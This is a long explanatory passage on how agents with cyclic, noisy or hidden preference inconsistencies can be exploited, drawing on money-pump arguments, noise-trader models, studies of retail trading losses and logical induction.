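To profit from a uniform fee, the exploiter must set it above the cost of handling a swap and below the smallest margin in the cycle. Suppose the agent would pay up to $5 to have A instead of B, $5 to have B instead of C, but only $0.40 to have C instead of A. At $1 a swap, it stops at A, just as if A were its favourite. At $0.30, it keeps going and pays $0.90 a round. An exploiter who knew the margins could charge $4, $4 and $0.30 for the three swaps and take $8.30 a round. Knowledge of the agent can therefore be worth a lot even when the exploiter can profit without it. If each swap costs the exploiter $0.50 in handling and wear, no uniform fee makes the cycle profitable, but the exploiter who knows the margins still makes $6.80 a round.

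She needs to stock only one of each item apart from the one the agent has, since every swap gives her back an item she can use later. But other people can read the notice too. If C sells for $50 more than A elsewhere, strangers with ordinary preferences will trade in A and $1 for C until she has none left. She has to choose items with nearly equal market prices, or set fees that reflect the differences. The items must also be tradable, which rules out many of the things people have cyclic preferences about. A person can hand back an employment contract, for example, but not a holiday they have already taken. *A confusion about preference orderings* notes that the money pump assumes an agent can trade one state of affairs for another.

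### Agents that remember or refuse

An exploiter who posts offers can't hide the schedule of trades from an agent with foresight, because anyone who reads the offers can see that the swaps lead back to the starting point.

The agent could protect itself by refusing to deal with the shop at all, but it would miss swaps it would benefit from, such as the one for D. An agent with memory can protect itself and give up less, if it uses the right rule. Never paying for something it has already given up is the wrong rule. Starting with A, the agent pays for C, pays for B, and then refuses to buy A back. It has lost $2 and is left with B, which it likes less than A.

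A better rule is to refuse anything the agent likes less than something it has already given up. The agent pays $1 for C, which it prefers to A, and then refuses B because it remembers having had A and prefers A to B. It ends up with C for $1, which is a trade it wanted. Under this rule, the agent prefers every new item to everything it held before, so it never returns to an item it gave up, and with n items it pays at most n − 1 times. Its preferences are still cyclic, and it doesn't need to foresee anything.

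More generally, *On Money Pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) shows that behaviour satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions can be invulnerable to money pumps and still meet a requirement called maximal opportunism. An assessor who finds a preference cycle therefore still has to find out what the agent does with its record of past trades.

Gustafsson considers this sort of defence irrational because, once the agent holds C, its earlier chance to keep A for nothing is a sunk cost. On this view, an agent that escapes by revising its preferences has conceded the argument against its original ones. Even if both points are right, the shopkeeper collects only $1 from the agent.

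The forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* opens with someone who had tried for months to think of a convincing case and failed. One contributor suggests that people can usually be pumped only a few times before they notice the loop and change their behaviour, and that finding the next loop may cost more than it earns. The closest example to a posted-offer pump is an anecdote about an acquaintance who would buy a new games console, realise he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console for much less than he had paid, and do it again a few months later, even though he remembered the earlier rounds. The shops and his buyers didn't need to know anything about his preferences or work together. The story is second-hand, and another contributor attributed it to a very short planning horizon, so his preferences may have changed when rent was due rather than being cyclic all along.

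### Preferences with no chargeable margin

An adversary can't always charge a fee to an agent with cyclic preferences. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes an agent that always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, but won't give up anything to get the option it prefers. It will trade around the cycle any number of times for free, but will refuse any trade that costs it even a cent.

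The standard reply is to charge less than a cent by using a lottery, in which the agent accepts a small chance of having to pay. The exploiter collects only sometimes but still risks nothing. Gustafsson suggests this for agents that care only about things that come in whole units, such as coins. The forum post's author answers that there is a limit to how small a chance anyone can physically produce, and that an agent might refuse even the smallest. A commenter thinks a one in a billion chance of paying $1 ought to be low enough for practical purposes, but the author replies that only the agent can decide that.

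Who is right hardly affects the agent's exposure. At odds of one in a billion, the shopkeeper would need a billion swaps to make $1 on average, and any handling cost would make her lose money. The author concedes that this agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between the three items.

An indifferent agent has no reason to trade, but this one keeps trading for as long as the offers are free, which could matter to somebody else. If it trades on behalf of an employer who pays a broker $2 per trade, and it gives no weight to the employer's money, the broker makes $6 from each round of three trades. An assessor should therefore ask who pays for an agent's trades, as well as what the agent itself would pay.

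### Rival shops

So far the agent has had only one place to trade. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, shows why this matters with the example of a person who thinks eating an apple will save their life and so values one at $10 million. The mistake costs them nothing, because they can buy an apple at the market price. But if they think only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge them up to $10 million.

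*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that, in competitive equilibrium, no consumer with time-separable preferences ever makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. This holds even if their preferences change from one day to the next, and whatever they believe, rightly or wrongly, about how they will behave later. Preferences are time-separable when the satisfaction from one day's consumption doesn't depend on what the person consumes on other days.

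In an example from Laibson's lecture, a man called Naif has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Each day he gives full weight to that day's consumption and half weight to every later day's. He expects that tomorrow he will weigh days two and three equally, but when tomorrow comes, he gives day three half the weight of day two.

| Naif's consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | Sole supplier | Competing traders |
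|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On the first day Naif wants to even out what he has on days two and three, and on the second day he wants to undo that trade. A sole supplier takes a cut each time, about a third of a unit in all, which leaves Naif with less on each day. Competing traders undercut each other until there is no cut left, so Naif makes both trades and ends up with what he started with. Foreseeing his change of mind would protect him even from the sole supplier.

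The sole supplier in this example makes take-it-or-leave-it offers that Naif is only just willing to accept, which requires knowing his preferences exactly.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the agent in the shop, whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment, but undercutting works against the shopkeeper too. If she charges $1 a swap, a rival can charge $0.90, and if they keep undercutting each other, the fee falls until it only covers handling. If handling costs $0.10 a swap, the agent still loses $0.30 a round, but nobody profits from it, so nobody has a reason to seek the agent out. Gustafsson doubts that competition helps the victims, because it lowers each exploiter's profit while the victims still lose their money. That would be true if the rivals shared the customers at the same fee, but undercutting also reduces what the victims lose.

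Trading costs also weaken the formal result. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that agents are immune to Dutch books when trading is free. When trading has a cost, they found Dutch books plausible only for agents with wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. The result also relies on time-separable preferences, although *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives another condition that can replace this assumption.

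Competition rules out Dutch books, but not other kinds of loss. In Laibson's second example, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and, after trading at fair prices, ends with 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same and nobody has taken a cut, so this isn't a Dutch book. Yet judged by the preferences of any of the three days, the consumer would have been better off without the market.

Competing firms can also keep profiting from customers' mistakes by offering everyone the same terms, without needing to know which customers will make them. Laibson describes banks with some customers who don't foresee extra charges. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to run, half the customers run up $40 in charges, and the other half avoid them with $10 worth of effort. Competition lowers the price of the account to $80, so the first group pays $120 and the second bears a total cost of $90. A rival that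 advertises a $100 account with no extra charges attracts no customers, because those who understand the advertisement do better by keeping their current account and avoiding the charges.

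## Assess noisy incoherence

Noisy incoherence spoils a planned series of trades, because the agent can drop out halfway. But an agent whose choices vary at random will sometimes pay too much for an item and sometimes sell it for too little, and an exploiter can profit from that without knowing when either will happen.

### A series the agent may abandon

Suppose a money pump has k steps and the agent accepts each one with probability p, whatever it did before. The exploiter gains G if the agent completes the series and otherwise loses L on average, after counting any fees it has collected. The agent completes the series with probability p^k, so the exploiter's expected gain is

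p^k × G − (1 − p^k) × L

In the three-item pump at $1 a swap, k is 3 and G is $3. If the agent accepts each swap 80% of the time, it completes all three swaps 51.2% of the time, and the exploiter makes money on average only if L is below about $3.15.

| Chance of accepting each swap | Series completed | Largest L at which the pump still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.7% | $18.03 |
| 90% | 72.9% | $8.07 |
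| 80% | 51.2% | $3.15 |
| 70% | 34.3% | $1.57 |
| 50% | 12.5% | $0.43 |

Longer series are more fragile. With ten swaps at 80% and $10 to gain, the agent finishes only 10.7% of the time, and L has to be below $1.20.

If the items are easy to resell, L is small and the exploiter may even profit because it keeps the fees, so noise gives the agent little protection in this case. With bets, L can be many times G, as it was for Vera's bookie.

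The formula also assumes that one refusal ends the series. If the exploiter can repeat each offer until the agent takes it, an agent that accepts 80% of the time completes a round in 3.75 offers on average, instead of three, and still loses the full $3. At 50%, a round takes six offers on average. The noise slows the pump but doesn't stop it, and it makes each refusal a weaker clue to which way a cycle runs.

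With repeated offers, an adversary can exploit an agent that has no preference cycle. Suppose the agent nearly always prefers A to B, but on one offer in ten it slips and pays $1 to swap A for B. When offered the chance to swap back for $1, it accepts nine times in ten. A round trip takes about 11 offers on average and costs the agent $2. The adversary therefore profits on average if each offer costs it less than $0.18 to make.

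### A buying price and a selling price

An exploiter can avoid the problem of unfinished series by always offering to trade in both directions. Dealers do this by posting one price at which they sell and a lower price at which they buy. The gap between the two prices is the bid-ask spread.

Suppose a collector values a certain stamp at $100 on average, but his valuation varies from one offer to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10. In each round, a dealer makes one offer to sell him the stamp for $107.50 and one to buy it for $92.50. He accepts the first if his valuation is above $107.50 and the second if it is below $92.50, each of which has a probability of about 22.7%. Measured against the average valuation of $100, either trade earns the dealer $7.50, so her expected gain is about $3.40 a round.

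In general, if the valuation varies around v with standard deviation s, and the dealer sells at v + d and buys at v − d, her expected gain per round is

2d × the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds d/s

If she sets d too low, she trades often but earns little each time, and if she sets it too high, she hardly trades at all. With s at $10, she would make about $2 a round if d were either $2.50 or $15. The best d is about three-quarters of s, which earns her about 0.34 × s a round. So if the collector became twice as erratic, raising s to $20, the dealer could double d and make about $6.80 a round.

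Each stamp the adversary sells at $107.50 and later buys back at $92.50 earns her $15, whatever stamps are really worth, and she does this without predicting any individual choice. After 100 rounds her expected profit is $340, but her sales and purchases balance only on average, so she will typically be about six stamps over or short.

She does need to know roughly where the collector's valuations are centred. If she thinks the average is $110, and so offers to sell at $117.50 and buy at $102.50, she sells in 4% of rounds and buys in 60%. If stamps resell for $100, she loses about $0.80 a round. But she is also buying 15 stamps for each one she sells, which gives her a good reason to lower her prices. An exploiter who offers to both buy and sell can find the centre of the valuations this way, without asking the collector anything.

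The calculation treats the swings as pure noise but, as with Vera, they may instead track the truth. If the collector's valuation always equals what the stamp turns out to be worth, he buys only when it is worth more than $107.50 and sells only when it is worth less than $92.50, and the dealer loses about $2.62 a round at the same prices. If she faces a mix of noisy and informed rounds and can't tell them apart, she breaks even when about 44% are noisy. Economists call the risk of trading with people who know more than you do adverse selection.

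The swings may also reflect changes in what the agent wants. Someone who buys an umbrella for $12 in the rain and sells it for $8 in a dry month has lost $4 but had the umbrella when they needed it. An assessor who sees an agent buying high and selling low has to check that nothing relevant changed in between.

### Independent and shared noise

A dealer with one noisy customer makes an uncertain profit. Whether more customers make her profit safer depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose she expects to make $1 from each of 10,000 customers, with a standard deviation of $20 per customer.

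| Correlation between any two customers' results | Expected profit | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $2,000 | Less than one in a million |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $20,100 | 31% |
| 1 | $10,000 | $200,000 | 48% |

If customers' errors are independent, they cancel out and the dealer can be almost certain of her profit. A correlation of only 0.01 between the errors is enough to remove that near-certainty. Any one customer's noise looks the same in every row, so an assessor cannot tell how attractive an agent is to exploiters from its own behaviour alone. That also depends on how many other agents make the same mistakes at the same time, as copies of one program could well do.

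The best-known model of shared noise comes from finance. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that traders with mistaken beliefs buy high and sell low, lose money to better-informed traders, and eventually disappear. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, replied that "noise traders", who trade on worthless signals as if they were information, can be unpredictable enough to keep better-informed traders from betting heavily against them.

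In their model, everyone lives for two periods. People invest when young, then sell their holdings to the next generation when old and spend the money. They can choose between two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r, forever. Anyone can turn one unit of consumption into one unit of the safe asset, or back again, so its price is always 1. The supply of the "unsafe" asset is fixed, so its price depends on demand.

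A share μ of the investors are noise traders. They overestimate the unsafe asset's next price by an amount ρ, which is drawn afresh for each generation from a normal distribution with mean ρ* and standard deviation σ. All the noise traders in a generation make the same error. The other investors, whom De Long and colleagues call sophisticated, have correct expectations. Both groups dislike risk equally. They value a portfolio at its expected final wealth minus γ times the variance of that wealth, so they buy less of the unsafe asset when its next price is more uncertain.

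The unsafe asset's price is then

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

To see how large the terms can be, suppose we measure everything in dollars, the safe asset costs $100, the dividend is 5%, half the investors are noise traders, ρ* and σ are both $2, and γ is 1.25.

| Term | What it stands for | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The value of the dividends | $100 |
| μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) | Today's noise traders are more or less optimistic than usual | Varies, with a standard deviation of $0.95 |
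| μρ*/r | Noise traders are optimistic on average | +$20 |
| −2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²] | Investors want compensation for the risk that the next noise traders are gloomier | −$45.35 |

On average, the unsafe asset sells for $74.65, although it pays exactly what the $100 asset pays.

### Why the sophisticated investors hold back

A sophisticated investor in the example can see that the asset is cheap. If he borrows $74.65 at 5% to buy one unit, he pays $3.73 in interest and receives a $5 dividend, so he makes $1.27 on average. But he has to sell it next period at a price that depends on the mood of noise traders who aren't in the market yet, so he holds only about 0.56 of a unit, while the average noise trader holds 1.44.

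A sophisticated investor knows exactly how today's noise traders are mistaken, but he cannot predict how mistaken the next ones will be. If he could, the resale price would be certain and he would bet without limit. De Long and colleagues say that noise traders "create their own space", because their unpredictability is the only source of risk in the model and keeps sophisticated investors away.

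This protection depends on the exploiter's deadline. An investor who lived forever could sell one safe asset short (borrow it and sell it), buy one unsafe asset, and keep the $25.35 difference. The dividend he receives would always cover the one he owes, and he would never have to sell the unsafe asset. De Long and colleagues conclude that noise trader risk is an important deterrent only when the noise traders' errors last about as long as the sophisticated investors' horizon, or longer.

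It also depends on the noise traders' errors being correlated across assets. If they were uncorrelated and each asset were a small part of the market, sophisticated investors could remove any mispricing by spreading their money over many assets, just as the dealer with 10,000 independent customers can ignore her risk on each one.

De Long and colleagues apply the model to closed-end funds, which own portfolios of shares and have shares of their own that trade on the stock market. A fund's shares often cost much less than its portfolio, and the discount fluctuates. In 1973 the economist Burton Malkiel recommended buying funds at discounts of 20–30%, but warned that the investor would do badly if "the discount widened in the future". Discounts on different funds tend to move together, so buying many funds doesn't remove this risk. A fund's discount shrinks when the fund announces that investors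 will be able to redeem their shares at full value, which gives the exploiter a date by which the gap must close.

### When noise traders earn more

Noise traders in this model can even earn more than the people betting against them. On average, their return exceeds that of sophisticated investors by

ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + σ²)/(2γμσ²)

Noise traders are optimistic, so they hold more of the unsafe asset and collect more of the reward for bearing its risk. This gain is the first term, ρ*, which is $2 in the example. Their optimism also pushes up the price they pay, which costs them $0.88 (the ρ*² term). They also time their purchases badly, buying most when other noise traders are buying, which costs another $0.88 (the σ² term). They come out $0.24 ahead per period.

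The σ² in the denominator represents the protection that noise gives the noise traders. Noise makes the price riskier, so the sophisticated investors bet less against the noise traders, whose mistakes then cost them less.

Noise traders earn more than sophisticated investors only if they are moderately optimistic on average. With the other figures unchanged, they earn $0.88 less if they are neither optimistic nor pessimistic on average, and $0.41 less if they overestimate the price by $4 on average. If they are pessimistic on average, they always earn less.

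The example also needs very risk-averse investors. They want $2.27 a period to hold one unit whose price typically swings by $0.95. If their risk aversion, γ, were below about 1.10, no amount of optimism would make the noise traders earn more than the sophisticated investors. If dividends were uncertain too, the sophisticated investors would have another reason to limit their positions, and noise traders could do well more easily.

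Higher average earnings don't make the noise traders better off. Given the true odds and their own dislike of risk, they would need an extra $1.76 a period to be as well off as the sophisticated investors. De Long and colleagues also warn that such variable returns might in the long run leave a few noise traders very rich and almost all of them poor. Noise traders in this model needn't be incoherent at any one moment, since each may hold consistent but wrong beliefs. The result still carries over to noisy incoherence, because unpredictability holds the exploiter back whatever its source.

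In *The limits of investor behavior*, Loewenstein and Willard (2006) object to the original model's assumptions about borrowing. They show that the price gap between identical assets disappears if asset owners have limited liability and withdrawals from the safe asset are limited. According to *Limits of Investor behavior* (2007), an account of their work from the University of Maryland's Smith School, the original model allows implausibly large borrowing and lets an asset that always pays positive dividends have a negative price. De Long and colleagues had anticipated part of this in an appendix to their working paper, *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (1987), which extends the results to prices that stay within bounds.

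The objection counts against the idea that a price gap can last forever between two assets everyone knows to be identical, but it counts much less against the idea an assessor needs, which is that a trader with a deadline can lose money on a correct bet.

Shared noise can also help an exploiter. *Social trading, correlated retail investing and non-fundamental speculation* (Russ, 2025) models small investors who follow the same tips on social media. The model builds on one by Albert Kyle from 1985, in which professional investors hide their trades among the orders of people trading for unrelated reasons. When those orders are correlated, they move prices more, and the professionals gain. Russ estimates that the correlation makes small investors' losses 5.1% larger, so a group that would have lost $100 loses about $105.

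The sophisticated investors in the first model are averse to risk and must sell to other investors whose mood they can't predict. The professionals in Kyle's model don't mind risk, and larger swings in other people's orders give them more to trade against. Shared noise is therefore a good defence only against exploiters who could be forced to close their positions at a bad moment.

### What individual investors lose

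Individual investors in Taiwan did worse than professionals, which suggests that noise does not reliably protect people. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan and found that trading reduced the annual return on individuals' combined portfolio by 3.8 percentage points. Their losses came to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product, or 2.8% of personal income, while institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year.

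Almost all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade immediately with offers already in the market. Someone who places such an order buys at the higher posted price or sells at the lower one, as the stamp collector did.

Only part of the money went to other traders, though. *The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026) restates the Taiwanese losses as about 2.3% of the stock market's value a year, including 0.6 percentage points of gross trading losses. Much of the rest went on costs such as commissions and taxes, which a perfectly coherent person who traded as often would also have paid.

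Kadan and Manela also estimate what noise traders lose in the United States. If a trader's order to buy 1,000 shares pushes the price up by $0.01, the trader pays $10 more than the shares cost a moment earlier. Kadan and Manela assume that informed traders spread their orders out smoothly to avoid moving the price. Sudden moves in orders and prices together then come only from noise traders, so data on all orders is enough to measure their losses, even if no one knows which orders are noise.

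They estimate that these losses came to only 0.04% of the market's value a year from September 2003 to December 2024. Over roughly the same period, investors paid active fund managers about 0.50% a year in fees. The American loss figure is a fifteenth of the Taiwanese one, but the comparison is rough because the two studies measure losses differently. Still, it suggests that the same kind of noise can cost people much more in one market than in another.

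India's market regulator, SEBI, has more recent figures for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Before costs, one side's gain on such a contract is the other side's loss. Business Today (2026) reports that 87.7% of individual traders lost money in the financial year 2025–26, and that individuals' gross losses were about 722 billion rupees. Open's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports that firms trading with their own money made about 440 billion rupees, that foreign investors made about 140 billion, and that entities using automated trading earned 99% of those two groups' profits.

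None of these studies tests whether the losers were incoherent. A coherent person with poor information also loses to someone better informed, and others may trade because they need cash or enjoy the gamble. The share of losers doesn't prove much by itself either, because most buyers of a fairly priced lottery ticket also lose. The total losses are better evidence. They show that professionals can take a lot of money from a large group without needing to predict what any one member will do next.

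### Who profits from retail trading

In *What is the value of retail order flow?*, Hoffmann and Jank (2024) studied a business very similar to the stamp dealer's. Five German firms specialise in trading with private investors, buying at one posted price and selling at a slightly higher one. Using regulatory records from July 2018 to June 2021, Hoffmann and Jank compared them with 21 firms that trade mostly on public exchanges, where some traders are well informed.

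| | Five retail dealers | 21 other trading firms |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer pays above or below the midpoint price | 0.044% | 0.059% |
| How far the price then moves against the dealer in 10 seconds | No detectable move | 0.045% |
| Time to halve an unwanted position | 15.9 minutes | 41.8 minutes |
| Average position left in a single stock, as a share of trading | 30% | 32% |
| Position left across all stocks | Under 1% | About 10% |
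| Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) | 17.85 | 7.42 |

The retail dealers charge slightly less than the other firms but keep nearly all of it, because their customers' orders don't predict where the price is going. The other firms lose most of what they charge to adverse selection. Retail orders also balance better. A dealer may end up with far too much of one stock but too little of another, and across about 270 stocks the imbalances almost cancel. The dealers sell any remaining excess on the public exchanges, so they don't rely on independent noise alone.

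A private investor who buys €1,000 of shares pays the dealer only about €0.44, but the average dealer handles €122 million of trades a day and takes in about €36,700. Hoffmann and Jank calculate that it would be worth a dealer giving up almost 60% of that revenue to trade with retail customers, whose orders carry no information, instead of trading on the exchanges.

The dealers make about half their money outside normal exchange hours, when only 15% of the trading takes place. They earn about six times as much per euro traded as during the day. They also take more risk then, because they can't pass unwanted shares on to the exchanges, so the higher earnings are partly payment for that risk.

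A dealer can earn the spread even if every customer is coherent, because the person who buys at the higher price and the one who sells at the lower price are usually different people who disagree, like Vera and her brother. An agent becomes a money pump only when it takes both sides itself, and then its loss grows with the number of trades it makes. Chicago Booth's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* reports that after a tax cut made day trading cheaper, day traders traded more and their estimated losses rose from about 6% of their portfolios a year to about 9%.

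## Assess hidden incoherence

A hidden inconsistency doesn't change, so an exploiter can search for it. The agent's exposure depends on how many questions the search takes, how many resources each question requires, and how much the exploiter can take from the agent after finding the inconsistency.

### Counting the places to look

Suppose an agent compares 100 items two at a time, always gives the same answer to the same question, and has one three-item preference cycle. The items form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. An exploiter that tested triples in random order would test about 80,000 of them, on average, before it found the cycle. It would do far better to ask about each pair once, because each answer applies to all 98 triples that contain the pair, and 4,950 answers are enough to check every triple.

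Some cycles are easier to find than others. Suppose an agent's preferences follow a ranking of 100 items, numbered from best to worst, except for one reversed pair. If the reversed items are neighbours, such as 40 and 41, there is no cycle, only a slightly different ranking. If they are two places apart, such as 40 and 42, there is exactly one cycle, because the agent prefers 40 to 41, 41 to 42, and 42 to 40. Reversing items 1 and 100 creates 98 three-item cycles, one through each item in between, so about one random triple in 1,650 is cyclic.

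An exploiter who knows the ranking and expects errors between near neighbours has only 98 pairs to check (1 with 3, 2 with 4, and so on up to 98 with 100). On average it finds the cycle after about 50 questions. Checking these pairs is reasonable because people make small errors between things they can hardly tell apart. The coffee drinker who couldn't taste a single lump of sugar had a cycle of this shape.

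An exploiter that doesn't know the agent's ranking can still find the cycle with relatively few questions. It can build a sorted list by inserting the items one at a time, comparing each new item with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. For 100 items this takes at most 573 questions. The reversed pair may scramble the order of the three items in the cycle, but the list will still contain a pair two places apart that the agent ranks the wrong way round. Checking all 98 pairs that are two places apart brings the total to at most 671 questions. This method relies on the error being small, meaning that the reversed items are close together in the ranking. If the reversed pair could be anywhere, the exploiter may have to ask about all 4,950 pairs.

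The exploiter usually can't avoid this search by offering every possible swap, because an agent that keeps trading up soon moves past a cycle in the middle of its ranking.

### Searching through noise

So far the agent has answered consistently. If its choices also vary at random, the exploiter learns little from one answer. Suppose the exploiter knows the ranking and wants to find out whether the agent prefers the lower-ranked of two items, which would mean choosing it 60% of the time. If the exploiter accepts a 5% chance of detecting a preference when the agent is indifferent and a 5% chance of missing a real one, it needs roughly 265 trials. That number rises steeply as the preference gets weaker.

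| How often the agent chooses the item it prefers | Trials per pair | Trials for 98 pairs | Trials for 4,950 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 2,400 | 119,000 |
| 70% | 62 | 6,100 | 307,000 |
| 60% | 265 | 26,000 | 1.3 million |
| 55% | 1,077 | 106,000 | 5.3 million |

Background knowledge also reduces the number of trials the exploiter needs. Without the ranking, it would need about 319 trials to test for a 60/40 preference in either direction. If it is already sure that the agent has a 60/40 preference and only needs to find the direction, it needs about 65.

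A long search also produces false alarms. If the agent were indifferent within every other pair, an exploiter with a 5% error rate would report about five nonexistent preferences among the 98 pairs and nearly 250 among the 4,950. Retesting the suspicious pairs removes most of these and adds only about 5% to the work, but each retest of the real preference has a 5% chance of rejecting it.

Noise therefore makes a hidden cycle much harder to find, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent safer. If the agent will sometimes pay to swap in either direction, an exploiter can charge it for going back and forth without finding a cycle, as with the agent that slipped on one offer in ten.

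### When a search pays

A search is worth making when the expected takings exceed the cost of probing:

m × q × T > N × c

Here m is the number of identical agents, q is the chance that they have a cycle the search will find, T is the amount the exploiter can take from each agent, N is the number of questions, and c is the cost of asking each question.

Suppose each question costs one cent, there is an even chance of a cycle, and an agent with a cycle pays $3 a round for ten rounds before it stops. The exploiter can expect to take $15 on average from each agent. To make the cases comparable, the table uses the same takings for noisy and noise-free choices.

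| Search | Questions | Cost | Identical agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady choices, 98 likely pairs | 98 | $0.98 | 1 |
| Steady choices, every pair | 4,950 | $49.50 | 4 |
| 60/40 choices, 98 likely pairs | 25,970 | $259.70 | 18 |
| 60/40 choices, every pair | 1,311,750 | $13,117.50 | 875 |

An exploiter that would lose thousands of dollars studying one agent can profit if it meets enough copies of that agent. Copies also make the search harder to notice. With 10,000 of them, the exploiter could check the 98 likely pairs by asking each copy two or three questions. No copy would have an unusual record, so an assessor who looks at only one could miss the search.

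The same rule explains why small inconsistencies can last. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting informed trading in prediction markets, cites a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that some mispricing has to remain when information is costly to gather. If prices already reflected all of that information, nobody would be paid for gathering it. By the same reasoning, an agent can keep a cycle worth $30 indefinitely if it costs $50 to find. Rival exploiters add to this protection if they can copy a profitable scheme once they see it working, since whoever paid for the search may not earn the money back.

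### An exploiter that can skip the search

All this assumes that the exploiter has to choose offers to fit the cycle, but an exploiter that stands between the agent and its market may not have to. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) studies a consumer whose purchases could have cost less in a different order. In its example, when one good costs $1 and a second costs $2, the consumer buys one unit of the first and two of the second. When the prices are reversed, he buys two of the first and one of the second. He spends $5 each time, but if he had swapped the two purchases, he would have got the same goods overall for $4 each time.

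If the prices vary at random, with each pair of prices equally common, a trader can make $1 a day. She sells the consumer whatever he asks for at the day's prices. For her own stock, she buys two units of the cheaper good and one of the more expensive good, for $4 in total. Over time, the goods she buys balance the goods she sells.

To plan this, she needs to know how often each set of prices occurs and how often the consumer wants each bundle. She doesn't need to know which bundle he buys at which prices, and that is where his inconsistency lies. If he buys sensibly, her purchases match his and she breaks even. Lanier and colleagues prove in general that a trader who knows only these frequencies makes as much per period in the long run as one who foresees every price and purchase.

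Her position has drawbacks. Like the stamp dealer, she may be short of stock for a long time. The test the consumer fails is also stricter than the usual one. He passes only if he maximises the value of what he buys minus what he pays, and some people who fail it still have consistent preferences in the ordinary sense.

The consumer in the example pays market prices and wastes $1 a day whether or not the trader exists. Her arrival only changes who gets that dollar. An assessor who wants to know how much an inconsistency harms an agent should therefore check what the agent would have lost without any adversary.

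### Inconsistencies that take too long to compute

An exploiter may see all of an agent's credences and still not know how to use the mistake in them. The agent that gave a provable conjecture a credence of 0.5 is an example.

Conflicts spread over many claims can be just as hard to see. Twenty yes-or-no claims have about a million combinations of answers, and 100 have more than 10^30. The exploiter may have to work out which combinations are possible before it can tell whether a set of bets wins in all of them.

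Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, applied this idea to financial markets. P = NP is the claim that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Nobody has proved or disproved it, but Maymin thinks it is probably false. Maymin argued that prices can reflect all the information in past prices only if P = NP, so markets are probably inefficient, and become more so as the record of past prices gets longer. This gives an agent with a hidden inconsistency only a little reassurance, because results of this kind concern the hardest cases, and a particular agent's mistake may be easy to find.

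The agent also cannot aim to be coherent, because it would have to know every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes the weaker requirement that no efficiently computable strategy should be able to exploit the agent.

### How logical induction defines exploitation

Each day the agent posts prices for mathematical claims and must buy or sell at those prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so its price is the agent's credence. The claims can be about anything a formal language can express, including what a program will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a claim that an opponent will cooperate. A separate process, such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes a growing list of theorems.

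Each trader is a program that takes the day's number and the prices so far, and decides what to buy and sell that day. It counts as efficient if the number of steps it takes on day n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. A trader limited to n³ steps, for example, could take a million steps on day 100.

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by the value of its holdings in every combination of answers that the theorems published so far don't rule out by propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"). A trader exploits the agent if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit.

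Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The proof appears on day 10.

| At the end of day | Trader has paid | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| 100 | $50 | +$50 | +$50 |

The trader never risked more than $4.50 and its gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the agent.

An ordinary Dutch book has to win whatever happens. This trader was allowed to risk a loss for nine days, but it had to be able to go on winning forever. The definition therefore covers exploiters who sometimes guess wrong, so it fits hidden incoherence better than a definition based on sure loss.

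A trader can also profit from claims that nobody ever settles. Suppose one can prove that at least one of two claims is true, but can't prove or disprove either of them alone. A trader buys ten shares in one at $0.20 and ten in the other at $0.30, paying $5. Once the proof appears, the shares are together worth at least $10. Like Alan's bookie, this trader profits from two inconsistent prices and needs no opinion about either claim.

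### Setting prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can set prices that no efficient trader can exploit. They call an agent with such prices a logical inductor and build one from three parts.

The part called MarketMaker handles a single trader by searching for a price at which the trader would neither buy nor sell. If the trader would buy at $0.60 and sell at $0.80, MarketMaker tries prices in between. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling might have no such price, so Garrabrant and colleagues require orders to change smoothly with the price. The trader may still buy at about $1 or sell at about $0, but it gains next to nothing. MarketMaker limits the trader's gains to at most $0.50 on day 1, $0.25 on day 2, and so on, which adds up to less than $1 in total.

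Budgeter takes a trader and scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than a set amount.

TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one trader. A computer can list every efficient trader, so the firm adds the first on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. It includes a copy of each trader for every possible budget, and gives less weight to traders further down the list and to copies with larger budgets. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too.

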